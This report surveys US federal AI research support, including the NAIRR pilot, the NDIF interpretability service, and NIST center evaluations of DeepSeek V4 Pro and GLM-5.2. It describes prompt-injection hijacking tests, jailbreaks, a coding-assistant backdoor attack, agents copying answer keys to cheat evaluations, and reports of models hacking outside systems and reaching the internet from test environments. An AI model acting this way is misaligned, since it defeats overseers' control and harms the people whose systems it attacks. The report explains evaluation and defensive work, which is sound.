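NSF's main public summaries of the NAIRR Pilot do not include a count of projects by topic. NSF could easily produce one, since the pilot's website is supposed to list every project with its abstract. Safety projects probably make up a small share of the total, and probably a smaller share than at the start. The first call for proposals, in 2024, focused mainly on safety topics, including reliability, interpretability, resistance to attack, and assurance that a model "obeys safety guarantees", in the pilot's words. Medicine and the environment were secondary. The Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024) accordingly listed AI safety and deepfake detection among the subjects of the first awards.

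By September 2025 the pilot had six focus areas. Only one included interpretability, security and trust, and it also covered methods for scientific discovery. The others included automation, simulation, the use of sensitive data, and training. Researchers who want to examine a model's internals are still eligible, but they now compete with many more people who want to use AI for something else.

NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*, a 2026 progress report, describes five projects. Two of them, on farm pests and cancer treatment, apply AI to other fields. A third tests how well AI systems can untie knots in a simulated world, which is evaluation but has little to do with safety. In the clearest safety study, researchers at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette found that an attacker could manipulate an AI coding assistant into inserting hidden malicious code while its output still looked normal. The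 fifth project, the National Deep Inference Fabric, lets other researchers do interpretability work. NSF chose these five to showcase the program, so they are weak evidence of the mix of topics among the other 800.

### The National Deep Inference Fabric

In May 2024 NSF gave Northeastern University $9 million to build the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that hosts large open-weight models and lets outside researchers experiment on their internals. David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern, directs it. NDIF runs on machines at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois. NSF also supports those machines, so the $9 million understates what the service costs the public.

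Suppose a researcher wants to know where in a model the decision to refuse a request takes shape. A standard method is activation patching. The researcher takes two nearly identical prompts, one that the model refuses and one that it answers, copies the activations at one layer from the refused prompt into the run on the other, and checks whether the model now refuses. If it does, that layer carries information that matters for refusal. The researcher then repeats the test at other layers. On NDIF, the work goes like this:

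1. The researcher installs NNsight, a free Python package, and registers for a free key. Anyone can use NNsight on their own hardware, but NDIF's *The Fabric* limits the NSF-funded machines to research and educational users with a US affiliation or collaborator.
2. They pick a hosted model. NNsight downloads an outline of its layers without the weights. If the developer restricts the model, the researcher first needs the developer's permission.
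3. They write the experiment in ordinary code, usually on a small model first, and then change one setting to run it remotely.
4. NNsight does not run the code line by line. It records every reading and every change as a graph, which is a compact list of operations and the points where they attach to the model. A change may not affect any value that it depends on, because the calculation would then loop back on itself.
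5. NNsight sends the graph to NDIF, where the model is already in memory, divided among several GPUs. Each GPU receives the whole graph and applies it to its own slice of the model.
6. NDIF sends back only the values that the researcher marked for saving.

In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues gave an 8-billion-weight Llama model the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in a middle layer to a high value. This reversed the meaning of the model's output, for example from "truth" to "lie". Setting the neurons takes three lines of code in NNsight.

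Many people can use the same copy of a model at once, since each user's changes apply only to that user's run. This saves time mostly because researchers don't have to load the model themselves. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion weights, the time to load a model on a researcher's own allocation grew almost in proportion to its size. On NDIF, loading time was negligible, although sending the request added a roughly constant delay. NDIF was faster overall for models with 3 billion weights or more.

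The amount of research the service has produced is harder to determine. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* claims more than 100 universities and labs and over 1,000 research citations. Researchers may cite NNsight after using it on a laptop, so the citations do not show how many studies ran on the shared machines. The uses also go beyond AI safety. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract, presents the tools to neuroscientists and compares changing a model's activations with lesion studies, which infer what a brain region does from the effects of damage to it.

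### What one study would cost

Llama 3.1 405B, which NDIF hosts, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each would hold it and leave room for a patching study.

A $5.3 million NSF award added 34 servers with four H100 GPUs each to a supercomputer in San Diego, according to *NSF Awards $5.3M Supplement to SDSC to Increase Expanse's AI Capabilities* (Bruch, 2024). That is about $39,000 per GPU, including its share of the server. At that price, 16 GPUs would cost about $620,000, more than three quarters of an $800,000 grant, before electricity and staff. If each GPU ran around the clock for five years, the hardware would cost about $0.89 per GPU-hour (one GPU running for one hour).

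If the researcher spends 60 working days on the study, they might use a NAIRR allocation to keep the model loaded for eight hours a day, which uses 480 hours × 16 GPUs = 7,680 GPU-hours. The GPUs would sit idle for most of that time while the researcher writes code and reads results, because the experiments are short. Testing each of Llama 3.1 405B's 126 layers at 16 positions in the prompt takes 2,016 runs. At an assumed ten seconds per run, that is 5.6 hours on 16 GPUs, or about 90 GPU-hours.

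| Route | Computing | Hardware cost | Who pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the servers | 16 GPUs | About $620,000 | The researcher's grant |
| NAIRR allocation, with the team loading the model itself | 7,680 GPU-hours | About $6,800 | NSF or another provider |
| NDIF | About 90 GPU-hours | About $80 | NSF |

A careful team could cut the middle figure by releasing the GPUs between experiments, though it would have to reload 810 gigabytes each time. The $80 figure holds only if other people keep the service busy, because one copy of the model, loaded all year, takes up 140,160 GPU-hours whether or not anyone uses it. With these numbers, sharing uses less computing than separate allocations only if at least about 19 such studies run in a year. A widely used model can reach that number more easily than an obscure one. NDIF now avoids this problem for some models by letting users load them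 on demand.

Either shared route would also fit well within NAIRR's normal scale. One of the proposals that Michael and Middelkoop describe as excellent is for 50,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train models.

### Open models and closed ones

NDIF hosts only open-weight models. Llama 3.1 405B was released in July 2024, and NDIF's *Get Started* also lists models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, released in January 2025. The strongest models are closed, so outside researchers cannot check whether interpretability results from older open models also hold for them. The results may carry over, since most large language models share a basic design.

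NAIRR offers some access to closed models. OpenAI promised up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and societal impact. Anthropic offered ten researchers access to Claude, but for work on climate change. This access lets researchers send prompts and read answers, as any paying customer can, which is enough for many evaluations but not for studying the models' activations.

Every provider has a seat on the matching committee, so a company could learn of a plan to expose weaknesses in its own model before the work begins. Applicants can ask to stay hidden from the private partners, provided they request only government-funded resources and no company credits. An evaluator who wants both secrecy and a closed model would do better to pay for access.

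A company could let outsiders study a closed model's internals without handing over its weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that developers could adopt their system for this purpose, and *NDIF resilient ecosystem* describes NNsight as a way to probe a large model "without taking custody of the weights". Developers may hesitate because detailed activations could help a competitor imitate a model or an attacker find its weak points. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge the risk of misuse. A developer could reduce that risk by admitting only approved researchers and limiting what they may save.

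An ordinary grant holder currently gets neither the unreleased models that the NIST center tests nor the access to frontier models that AI Forge has promised the universities it funds. The companies' own staff have tools for studying the internals of closed models. By 2021, Anthropic had built a tool called Garçon, which its researchers used to inspect and alter large models on a remote cluster.

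## What the NIST center tests and how

The NIST center has access that academic researchers lack, because frontier developers let its staff test models before release.

### A safety institute with a new job

NIST announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, just after President Biden signed his executive order on AI. The institute was meant to advance the science of AI safety and develop tests and guidelines for the risks of advanced systems. In February 2024, six House members from both parties were still asking for $10 million to set it up (Office of Rep. Haley Stevens, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024).

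In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute and redirected it toward security and competition. He complained in the department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". He gave the center six tasks, which NIST has kept under the center's latest name, with little change except replacing "AI" with "SI".

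One task, already mentioned, is to oppose foreign regulation. The others are to:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security
- compare American systems with those of adversaries, and track how widely people adopt foreign ones
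- search adversaries' systems for vulnerabilities, foreign influence and backdoors (hidden behaviors that a secret trigger sets off)
- coordinate testing with defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies.

The word "safety" does not appear in the list. The center's national security evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks", with cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons given as examples. That wording favors dangers that testers can measure today over more speculative ones, such as a future model escaping its developers' control.

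### How the center gets models

In August 2024, the institute signed its first agreements with developers, one with OpenAI and one with Anthropic. Each was a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of how two parties intend to cooperate. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models before and after their release and work with its UK counterpart to suggest safety improvements.

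On May 5, 2026, the center added testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Meta had not signed by late June, when the White House was pressing it to submit its models, according to Hale (2026), *We hope to sign the agreement soon*.

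NIST (2026) told its advisory committee in a March briefing that a developer that signs a memorandum waives its terms of service as well as giving the center early access. Those terms would normally forbid the jailbreaks and other attacks that a security tester has to try. The two sides also share results confidentially, so the company can fix a weakness before outsiders hear of it.

Developers often also supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. A model that refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent may still be able to, and a determined attacker may get past the refusal, so testers need a version that answers to measure the worst case. Developers can switch off protections outside the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous answers, but refusals trained into the model are harder to remove. If the model still refuses some tasks, its score will understate what it can do.

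Some tests require classified knowledge. A nuclear weapons specialist, for instance, may be unable to say in an unclassified setting whether a model's answer is correct. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and the center leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which brings in experts from other agencies. In March 2026 its members came from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. They help run evaluations, and the taskforce passes findings to national security officials.

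NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) describes security improvements that both companies made after testing by the center and the UK institute. OpenAI wrote that the center had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker could have combined them to take over the session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

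The public sees few such results. In late 2024 the institute and its UK counterpart published joint tests of two American models, but the assessments the institute has published since then mainly concern Chinese models. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, the review process that the White House created in 2026 doesn't require the government or companies to publish findings or disclose that a review took place. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also raised doubts about the center's distance from the White House, saying that its staff had begun reporting there informally.

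### A published evaluation, step by step

In April 2026 the center tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to find out how far the model trailed the best American ones and what it cost to use. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), published on May 1, describes the work in enough detail to follow.

The center did not need an agreement with DeepSeek to test V4 Pro, because anyone can download the model's weights. Its staff ran the model on cloud GPUs with the settings DeepSeek recommends. They then repeated one of DeepSeek's tests and got the same result, which makes it unlikely that a setup mistake lowered the model's scores.

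The NIST center tested V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. It chose them before seeing any results, so it could not pick the tests that V4 Pro failed. PortBench and part of ARC-AGI-2 are not public, which reduces the chance that a model saw the questions during training and remembered the answers.

In some tests the model works as an agent, taking many steps with software tools. For these tests, the center gave every model the same simple control program and the same budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Output tokens count in full toward the budget. New input tokens count at 23%, and all input tokens, including new ones and repeats, count at a further 2%. An agent that wrote 100,000 tokens and read 10 million, of which 400,000 were new, would use 392,000 tokens of its budget.

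| Benchmark | Task | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimated) |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported problems in real software | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another language | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad and PhD-level science problems | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
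| GPQA-Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Solve abstract reasoning puzzles | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Solve competition mathematics problems | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
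| Overall rating | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are OpenAI models, and Opus 4.6 is Anthropic's. GPT-5.4 mini has no ARC-AGI-2 result because the run had technical problems.

A plain average of these percentages would mislead, since one point on a hard benchmark does not mean the same as one point on an easy one. The center instead used item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for exams. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on the model's ability θ and the task's difficulty δ:

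p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. A computer searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores from the 35 models and 16 benchmarks. The center gave each of the five subjects equal weight, and each benchmark equal weight within its subject. It then put ability on a scale like chess Elo ratings, where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

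V4 Pro's rating is 460 points below GPT-5.5's, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the method predicts that GPT-5.5 succeeds about 93% of the time and Opus 4.6 about 76%. V4 Pro's rating has a margin of ±28 points and GPT-5.4 mini's has a margin of ±46, so their ranges overlap.

The center converted differences in ratings into time by plotting the best public American and Chinese models by release date. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old. DeepSeek had reported that V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

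To compare costs, the center excluded American models that performed significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or charged significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It then compared the full cost of tasks that both models had solved, because one model may need more tokens than the other. V4 Pro's developer charges $1.74 per million tokens of new input, $0.0145 for input stored from an earlier step, and $3.48 for output. The prices for GPT-5.4 mini are $0.75, $0.075 and $4.50. For example, an agent that reads 100,000 new tokens and 3 million stored ones, and writes 30,000, would cost about 32 cents with V4 Pro and 44 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

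V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven benchmarks in the comparison, with costs from 53% lower to 41% higher. The comparison leaves out failed attempts, which customers also pay for. Still, the result counts in favor of the center's independence, because the center published a finding that favors a Chinese competitor. In September 2025 it had found that DeepSeek's earlier models trailed American ones on cost, performance and security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

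### What critics say about the method

Live in the Future, an independent website, objects that a single rating hides large differences between subjects. It suggests V4 Pro might be only weeks behind in mathematics but more than a year behind in hacking. The center's figures support the general point. Its formula assumes that a more capable model has better odds on every task, yet V4 Pro narrowly beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, even though V4 Pro's overall rating is 199 points lower.

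The result also depends on how the subjects are weighted. Hacking and abstract reasoning each had one benchmark among the nine, so one test in those subjects can count for as much as all three in mathematics. V4 Pro did badly on both. Its hacking score is an estimate, because the center ran only some of the tasks and estimated the rest with the same statistical method. The eight-month figure would probably shrink if mathematics and science counted for more.

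Live in the Future also notes that the center did not test images, languages other than English, or the ability to find information in very long documents. V4 Pro can take in a million tokens at once, so a long-document test might have improved its standing.

DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 points on PortBench, a private programming benchmark, but by only 5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public one. The difference could arise because V4 Pro learned from public test questions or because it is worse at long programming jobs, and the center's evaluation cannot show which explanation is right.

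A secret test protects against memorized answers, but outsiders cannot check whether it is a good test. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) calls for verification against safety benchmarks that are "public and interpretable". He says he established the center and now runs a company, Axiomatic AI. The center could partly meet this demand by describing a private benchmark in detail and releasing a few sample tasks. It has promised an in-depth description of PortBench.

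Every benchmark leaves a gap between testing and ordinary use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, told WUSF in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to generalize results much beyond the test settings. Two models with equal ratings may differ a good deal once companies build products around them.

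### A broader assessment: GLM-5.2

Two months later the center published a wider study of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released on June 16, 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model as similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was about six months older. In hacking, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, which was only about four months older. This time the center fitted a separate rating for hacking, which addresses part of the objection to using a single number.

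The center also tested whether outsiders could make the model act against its user. It hid malicious instructions in the files of a simulated office with email, a calendar and documents. An agent is hijacked if, for example, it reads an email telling it to send private data to a stranger and does so. None of 31 publicly known attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The center then used its own software to search for attacks tailored to each model. Hijacking GLM-5.2 took more attempts than hijacking other open-weight models, but fewer than hijacking the closed American ones.

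GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models did. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so these results show only how easily a person can misuse it by typing requests.

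For the capability tests, the center switched off the external safeguards of three American models but left their trained refusals in place. It tested safeguards on the public versions, so the hacking scores from the capability tests and the refusal rates from the safeguard tests come from different versions of the models.

Small choices moved the scores as well. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics until the center used a prompt that Z.ai supplies.

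### Research the center buys or shares

NIST planned from the start to pay outside groups for safety research. On December 14, 2023, Frank Lucas and Zoe Lofgren, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Science Committee, wrote to NIST's director with four other members to question how it would choose the recipients. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023), published by the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, describes the letter.

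The letter did not name them. According to *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, a news report from that month, two people with knowledge of the plan said one was RAND, a policy research organization. The members cited a RAND study of AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review.

Their concern was reasonable. Applicants who lose in NSF's merit review know that the agency considered rival proposals. When an agency picks a grantee without a competition, outsiders can't tell whether it chose the group for its ability or its connections. The counterargument is that few organizations in 2023 knew how to test whether a model could help someone make biological weapons, and that journal peer review is slow for this kind of testing. NIST could have addressed both points with a short open call and a panel of outside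 experts.

NIST's March 2026 briefing lists RAND among the organizations that share benchmarks or data with the center under cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) and similar arrangements. The others include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do; SecureBio, which works on preventing pandemics; and more than 290 members of NIST's AI consortium. The outside party receives no federal money under a CRADA, so these agreements don't require a decision about who deserves a grant.

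In September 2024 NIST announced $6 million for a joint center with Carnegie Mellon University on measuring AI. The university said the center would work with partners in fields including education, finance, transportation and energy. HigherGov, a database of federal awards, lists a two-year grant starting in October 2024, so the original term has ended. At $3 million a year, the grant was worth far more annually than any single NSF safety grant. According to Carnegie Mellon's *AI Measurement Science & Engineering (AIMSEC)*, the researchers work on designing, testing and monitoring systems whose weaknesses leave them open to manipulation and failure.

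The center's March 2026 CRADA with OpenMined, a nonprofit that writes free software, addresses a problem common to all this testing. Developers are reluctant to hand over their models, as are testers to share secret questions that might end up in training data. NIST's *Announcement* (2026) describes the goal as rigorous testing even when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential.

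OpenMined's main tool, PySyft, lets researchers analyze data that they never see. Imagine a hospital that wants to know how well an AI system reads its patient records:

1. The hospital keeps the records on its own server and gives the researcher made-up records in the same format.
2. The researcher writes the test on the made-up records and sends the code to the hospital.
3. Hospital staff check that the code does not reveal anything about individual patients, and run it on the real records.
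4. The researcher receives only the result, such as the percentage of correct answers.

This arrangement protects the hospital's data, but the hospital can read the researcher's code and any questions in it. Protecting both sides' secrets is harder and usually requires hardware that neither side can look inside while the test runs. Joint research on that problem could help safety a great deal, because outsiders could then test closed models without either side having to trust the other. NIST is also considering more routine uses, such as measuring how much AI raises workers' productivity.

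Another CRADA, signed with the data company Scale AI in February 2025, produced its first benchmark in October 2026. The center chose the subject, chemistry with peaceful and harmful uses, and Scale AI helped build a test of 600 questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 frontier models averaged roughly 50% accuracy, and the best scored about 67%.

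The models were worse at judging which questions to answer than at chemistry. Researchers expected them to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, but found no such pattern. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale AI produced these figures itself and hopes to build more such tests for the government.

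### Safety science and capability measurement

Most of the center's publications on particular models measure capability. The DeepSeek V4 Pro study covers only ability and price. It helps safety indirectly, because officials who know how well a model hacks can judge how urgently defenders need to prepare. The center has also tested Chinese models for political bias. Its study of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking included a "CCP alignment score", which measures agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, not alignment in the AI safety sense.

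The hijacking research is a clearer contribution to safety. The center first published on the subject in January 2025 and released its improved test code for others to use. Its search software tries many attacks, keeps the most successful, varies them and tries again. The software also records how much effort a successful attack takes. This is more informative than a pass or fail on a fixed list, because a model can resist every known attack and still be vulnerable to one written specifically for it.

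The center has also studied agents that cheat on evaluations to get a higher score. This work is useful to both evaluation and alignment research, because an agent that copies an answer key it finds on the test computer makes the benchmark useless as a measure of skill and also does something its developers did not want. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* lists related work on statistical uncertainty and on how reliably one AI model can grade another. These methods help anyone who tests a model, including developers of safety tests that the center would never run itself.

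The same list of example projects includes almost no interpretability research. The closest item is the feasibility of detecting backdoors, which may involve looking inside a model. The agreements don't rule out more of this research, but the center's tasks give its staff little reason to choose it over a new test for hacking or biology.

A more serious gap is that neither the V4 Pro study nor the GLM-5.2 study measures how often a model starts an attack that nobody requested. Both measure how well a model attacks software, and the GLM-5.2 study also measures whether it refuses a person who asks for help. Unrequested attacks are now a demonstrable risk. Taylor notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in the summer of 2026 that their systems had hacked outside systems during testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports four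 such cases at Anthropic, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments.

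## How NIST turns measurement research into voluntary guidance

The NIST center has time to test only a few models. Companies, universities and independent testers do most AI evaluation, and NIST can improve their work only by publishing methods they choose to use. A method usually starts as a research question, then goes through workshops, a public draft and a revision before companies, government buyers or lawmakers adopt it.

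### From research question to published guidance

NIST has published open questions that include how much a benchmark score depends on the prompt and how an evaluator can tell whether a model saw the test questions in training. In the center's own work, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores rose when staff used Z.ai's prompt.

Staff then collect what practitioners already know. For NIST AI 800-4, a report on monitoring AI systems after their release, the center held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed the research literature, according to NIST. Monitoring can mean logging incidents or studying how people use a system at work. It matters because a model that passed its tests may behave differently with real users. The resulting report, *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), sorts the difficulties into gaps, barriers and open questions, and quotes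 practitioners who repeatedly asked for guidance on methods. It leaves most of the solutions to later work, and does not tell a hospital, for example, how often to recheck its AI system.

Other research leads directly to a usable technique. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes NIST AI 800-3, a February 2026 report that separates two quantities evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on the whole population of similar questions. If a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives the same answers every time, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70%. If the questions are a random sample from a large pool, the estimate of its generalized accuracy is 70%, give or take about 9 points. NIST suggests estimating generalized accuracy with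 generalized linear mixed models, close relatives of the method the center used to rate DeepSeek V4 Pro.

NIST normally publishes its guidance as a draft first and asks for comments. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced the draft of AI 800-2 on January 30, 2026. The draft covers choosing a benchmark, running the test, and analyzing and reporting the results. For 60 days, anyone could email comments in any form. NIST asked which practices were well established, which were only emerging, and when another kind of evaluation would work better. It did not plan to publish the comments, although they may be subject to disclosure. This makes it hard for outsiders to see whose objections changed a document, and the companies that sell AI models have the resources to write the most detailed objections.

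Comments can change the guidance. In January 2025 the center issued a second draft of AI 800-1, its guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. According to a Federal Register notice, the new version included two new appendices and changes based on the first round of comments. *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, welcomed several changes in line with the group's earlier feedback, such as more detail on timelines. But the center had written the draft to carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked five days after the draft's release.

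NIST can move faster when it has an older document to adapt. On May 14, 2026, it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. By October it had published ten voluntary practices with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The practices build on NIST's existing advice for handling cyberattacks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they apply when an AI agent, without instruction, undermines its operator's rules or safeguards during training or testing. The agencies advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut down unwanted behavior, confirm that they have contained the agent before it resumes work, and notify the government. The workshop report came out on November 2, after the guidance, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

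This guidance covers the unrequested attacks that the center's published model studies had not measured. It cannot require companies to report such attacks, but it lists steps for companies that want to respond well.

### The November 2026 draft on uplift

On November 24, 2026, the center published a draft on evaluating uplift, meaning how much an AI system improves what a person can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft, SP 2400-801, until February 22, 2027.

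A benchmark tests the model alone, while an uplift study compares people who have the model with people who don't. A model might score very well on biology questions and still be little use to someone with no laboratory training, or score poorly and still help a great deal if its users can spot its mistakes. Safety researchers mostly study uplift to find out whether a model would help someone do harm. The same design can measure how much AI raises the productivity of programmers or lawyers, and the AI Action Plan also recommends that NIST study this.

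The standard design for an uplift study is a randomized controlled trial, the method used to test drugs. Researchers randomly choose which participants get the AI system, set everyone the same task and compare the results. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 experts about 16 uplift studies they had run. All but one of the studies were randomized trials. They ranged from under 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Six dealt mainly with biology, and seven tried to measure how much a model could help an attacker in the worst case.

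Staggered product releases allow a study that takes fewer resources. If a company gives a new AI tool to some offices before others for practical reasons, such as limited server capacity, researchers can compare the offices during the gap. One of the experts told Paskov and colleagues that companies often release in phases anyway, so the main extra work is coordinating with academics. This design suits questions about productivity better than questions about attackers, because attackers won't report their results.

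### A small uplift study, worked through

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps students repair a security flaw in a program within one day. They give 55 students the chatbot and let another 55 use ordinary web search. If 22 students (40%) succeed with the chatbot and 11 (20%) succeed with web search, the measured uplift is 20 percentage points.

The true uplift could be quite different, because another 110 students would have produced somewhat different numbers. The standard error of the difference is

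√(0.20 × 0.80 / 55 + 0.40 × 0.60 / 55) ≈ 0.085

or 8.5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, so it runs from about 3 points to 37. The chatbot probably helps, but the study cannot distinguish a slight improvement from one that nearly triples the success rate.

A result of "no significant uplift" needs the same care. If 13 students had succeeded with the chatbot and 11 without it, the measured uplift would be under 4 points, with an interval from a 12-point loss to a 19-point gain. A developer could truthfully report no significant effect even if its model nearly doubled the success rate.

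Researchers can work out in advance how many people they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people, where p₁ is the success rate without AI and p₂ is the rate with it.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed in each group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 40% | 79 |
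| 20% | 30% | 291 |
| 1% | 3% | 766 |

With 55 people in each group, the imaginary study had only about a 65% chance of detecting a true doubling. The last row is the most important for safety. Nearly all novices fail at the tasks that worry officials most, so even if a model tripled their chances of success, the effect would be hard to detect without well over a thousand participants. Only three of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had more than 1,000. Researchers can partly avoid the problem by scoring each step of a task separately, because more people will complete one step than the whole task.

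### Why uplift is hard to measure

Adding participants reduces random error but does not help if the study compares the wrong things. Paskov and colleagues found that researchers disagree about what "without AI" should mean. Some control groups get web search, while others get human experts or different software. Search engines and office programs now contain AI, so a group with no AI would not resemble ordinary life.

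Some control group participants also cheat. In an uplift study they can open a chatbot on a phone, whereas patients in a drug trial usually can't buy the experimental drug. If 11 of the 55 students in the search group secretly used the chatbot, that group's expected success rate would rise from 20% to 24%, and the apparent uplift would fall from 20 points to 16. Researchers have responded by locking down laptops, scheduling the two groups separately, and letting participants admit cheating without penalty at the end so that their data can be excluded.

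An AI system can change during a study. One expert described a model that began refusing more requests while a cybersecurity study was still being planned, after an update that the researchers could not undo. Of the nine difficulties that Paskov and colleagues list, this is the only one they consider specific to language models, because drug companies do not change a drug during a trial without telling the doctors. Developers could solve the problem by guaranteeing a fixed version for the length of a study. The NIST center is better placed than most universities to ask for this, since it already has agreements with several developers.

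The people in the study may not resemble the people researchers worry about. Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they use students or professionals, who have different skills and motives. Participants also vary in how well they use AI. An expert at an AI company expected little uplift in complete beginners, but thought the same people might do much better after six months of practice. Participants also know whether they have a chatbot, so some of the effect may come from confidence or extra effort.

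These problems limit what officials can safely conclude. A study that finds no uplift on one route to an attack does not rule out uplift on others. Results also go out of date. In a 2025 laboratory trial, AI did not help novices, and *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models had often given them wrong advice. Newer models gave more accurate advice. The trial was a fair measurement of mid-2025 models, but it offers no reassurance about current ones.

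NIST could help most by setting rules for reporting. Paskov and colleagues heard complaints that developers' summaries often omit basic facts, such as whether participants had a day or a week. A short standard form listing the model version, the control group, the time limit, the participants' experience and the confidence interval would take developers little effort and reveal few secrets. It would also make studies easier to compare, even when the teams can't publish their tasks.

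### The consortium and the withheld-data platform

Much of the outside expertise behind NIST's AI documents comes from the consortium it announced in February 2024. In May 2026 NIST dropped "Safety Institute" from the consortium's name and reorganized it into six task groups. According to MeriTalk, they cover draft standards for testing, the annotation of AI risks, evaluation and measurement methods, bias and other limitations of generative AI, documentation cards (short descriptions of a model or dataset), and chemical and biological security.

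FedScoop saw the change as part of a trend away from safety, and the new official aims of innovation and adoption support that reading. The work has changed less than the name. The old institute was concerned with chemical and biological security, and by October 2026 the consortium also had a Task Group 8 on agents' capabilities, monitoring and containment, whose members gave feedback on the incident practices. Containing an AI agent that ignores its instructions is a central problem in AI safety.

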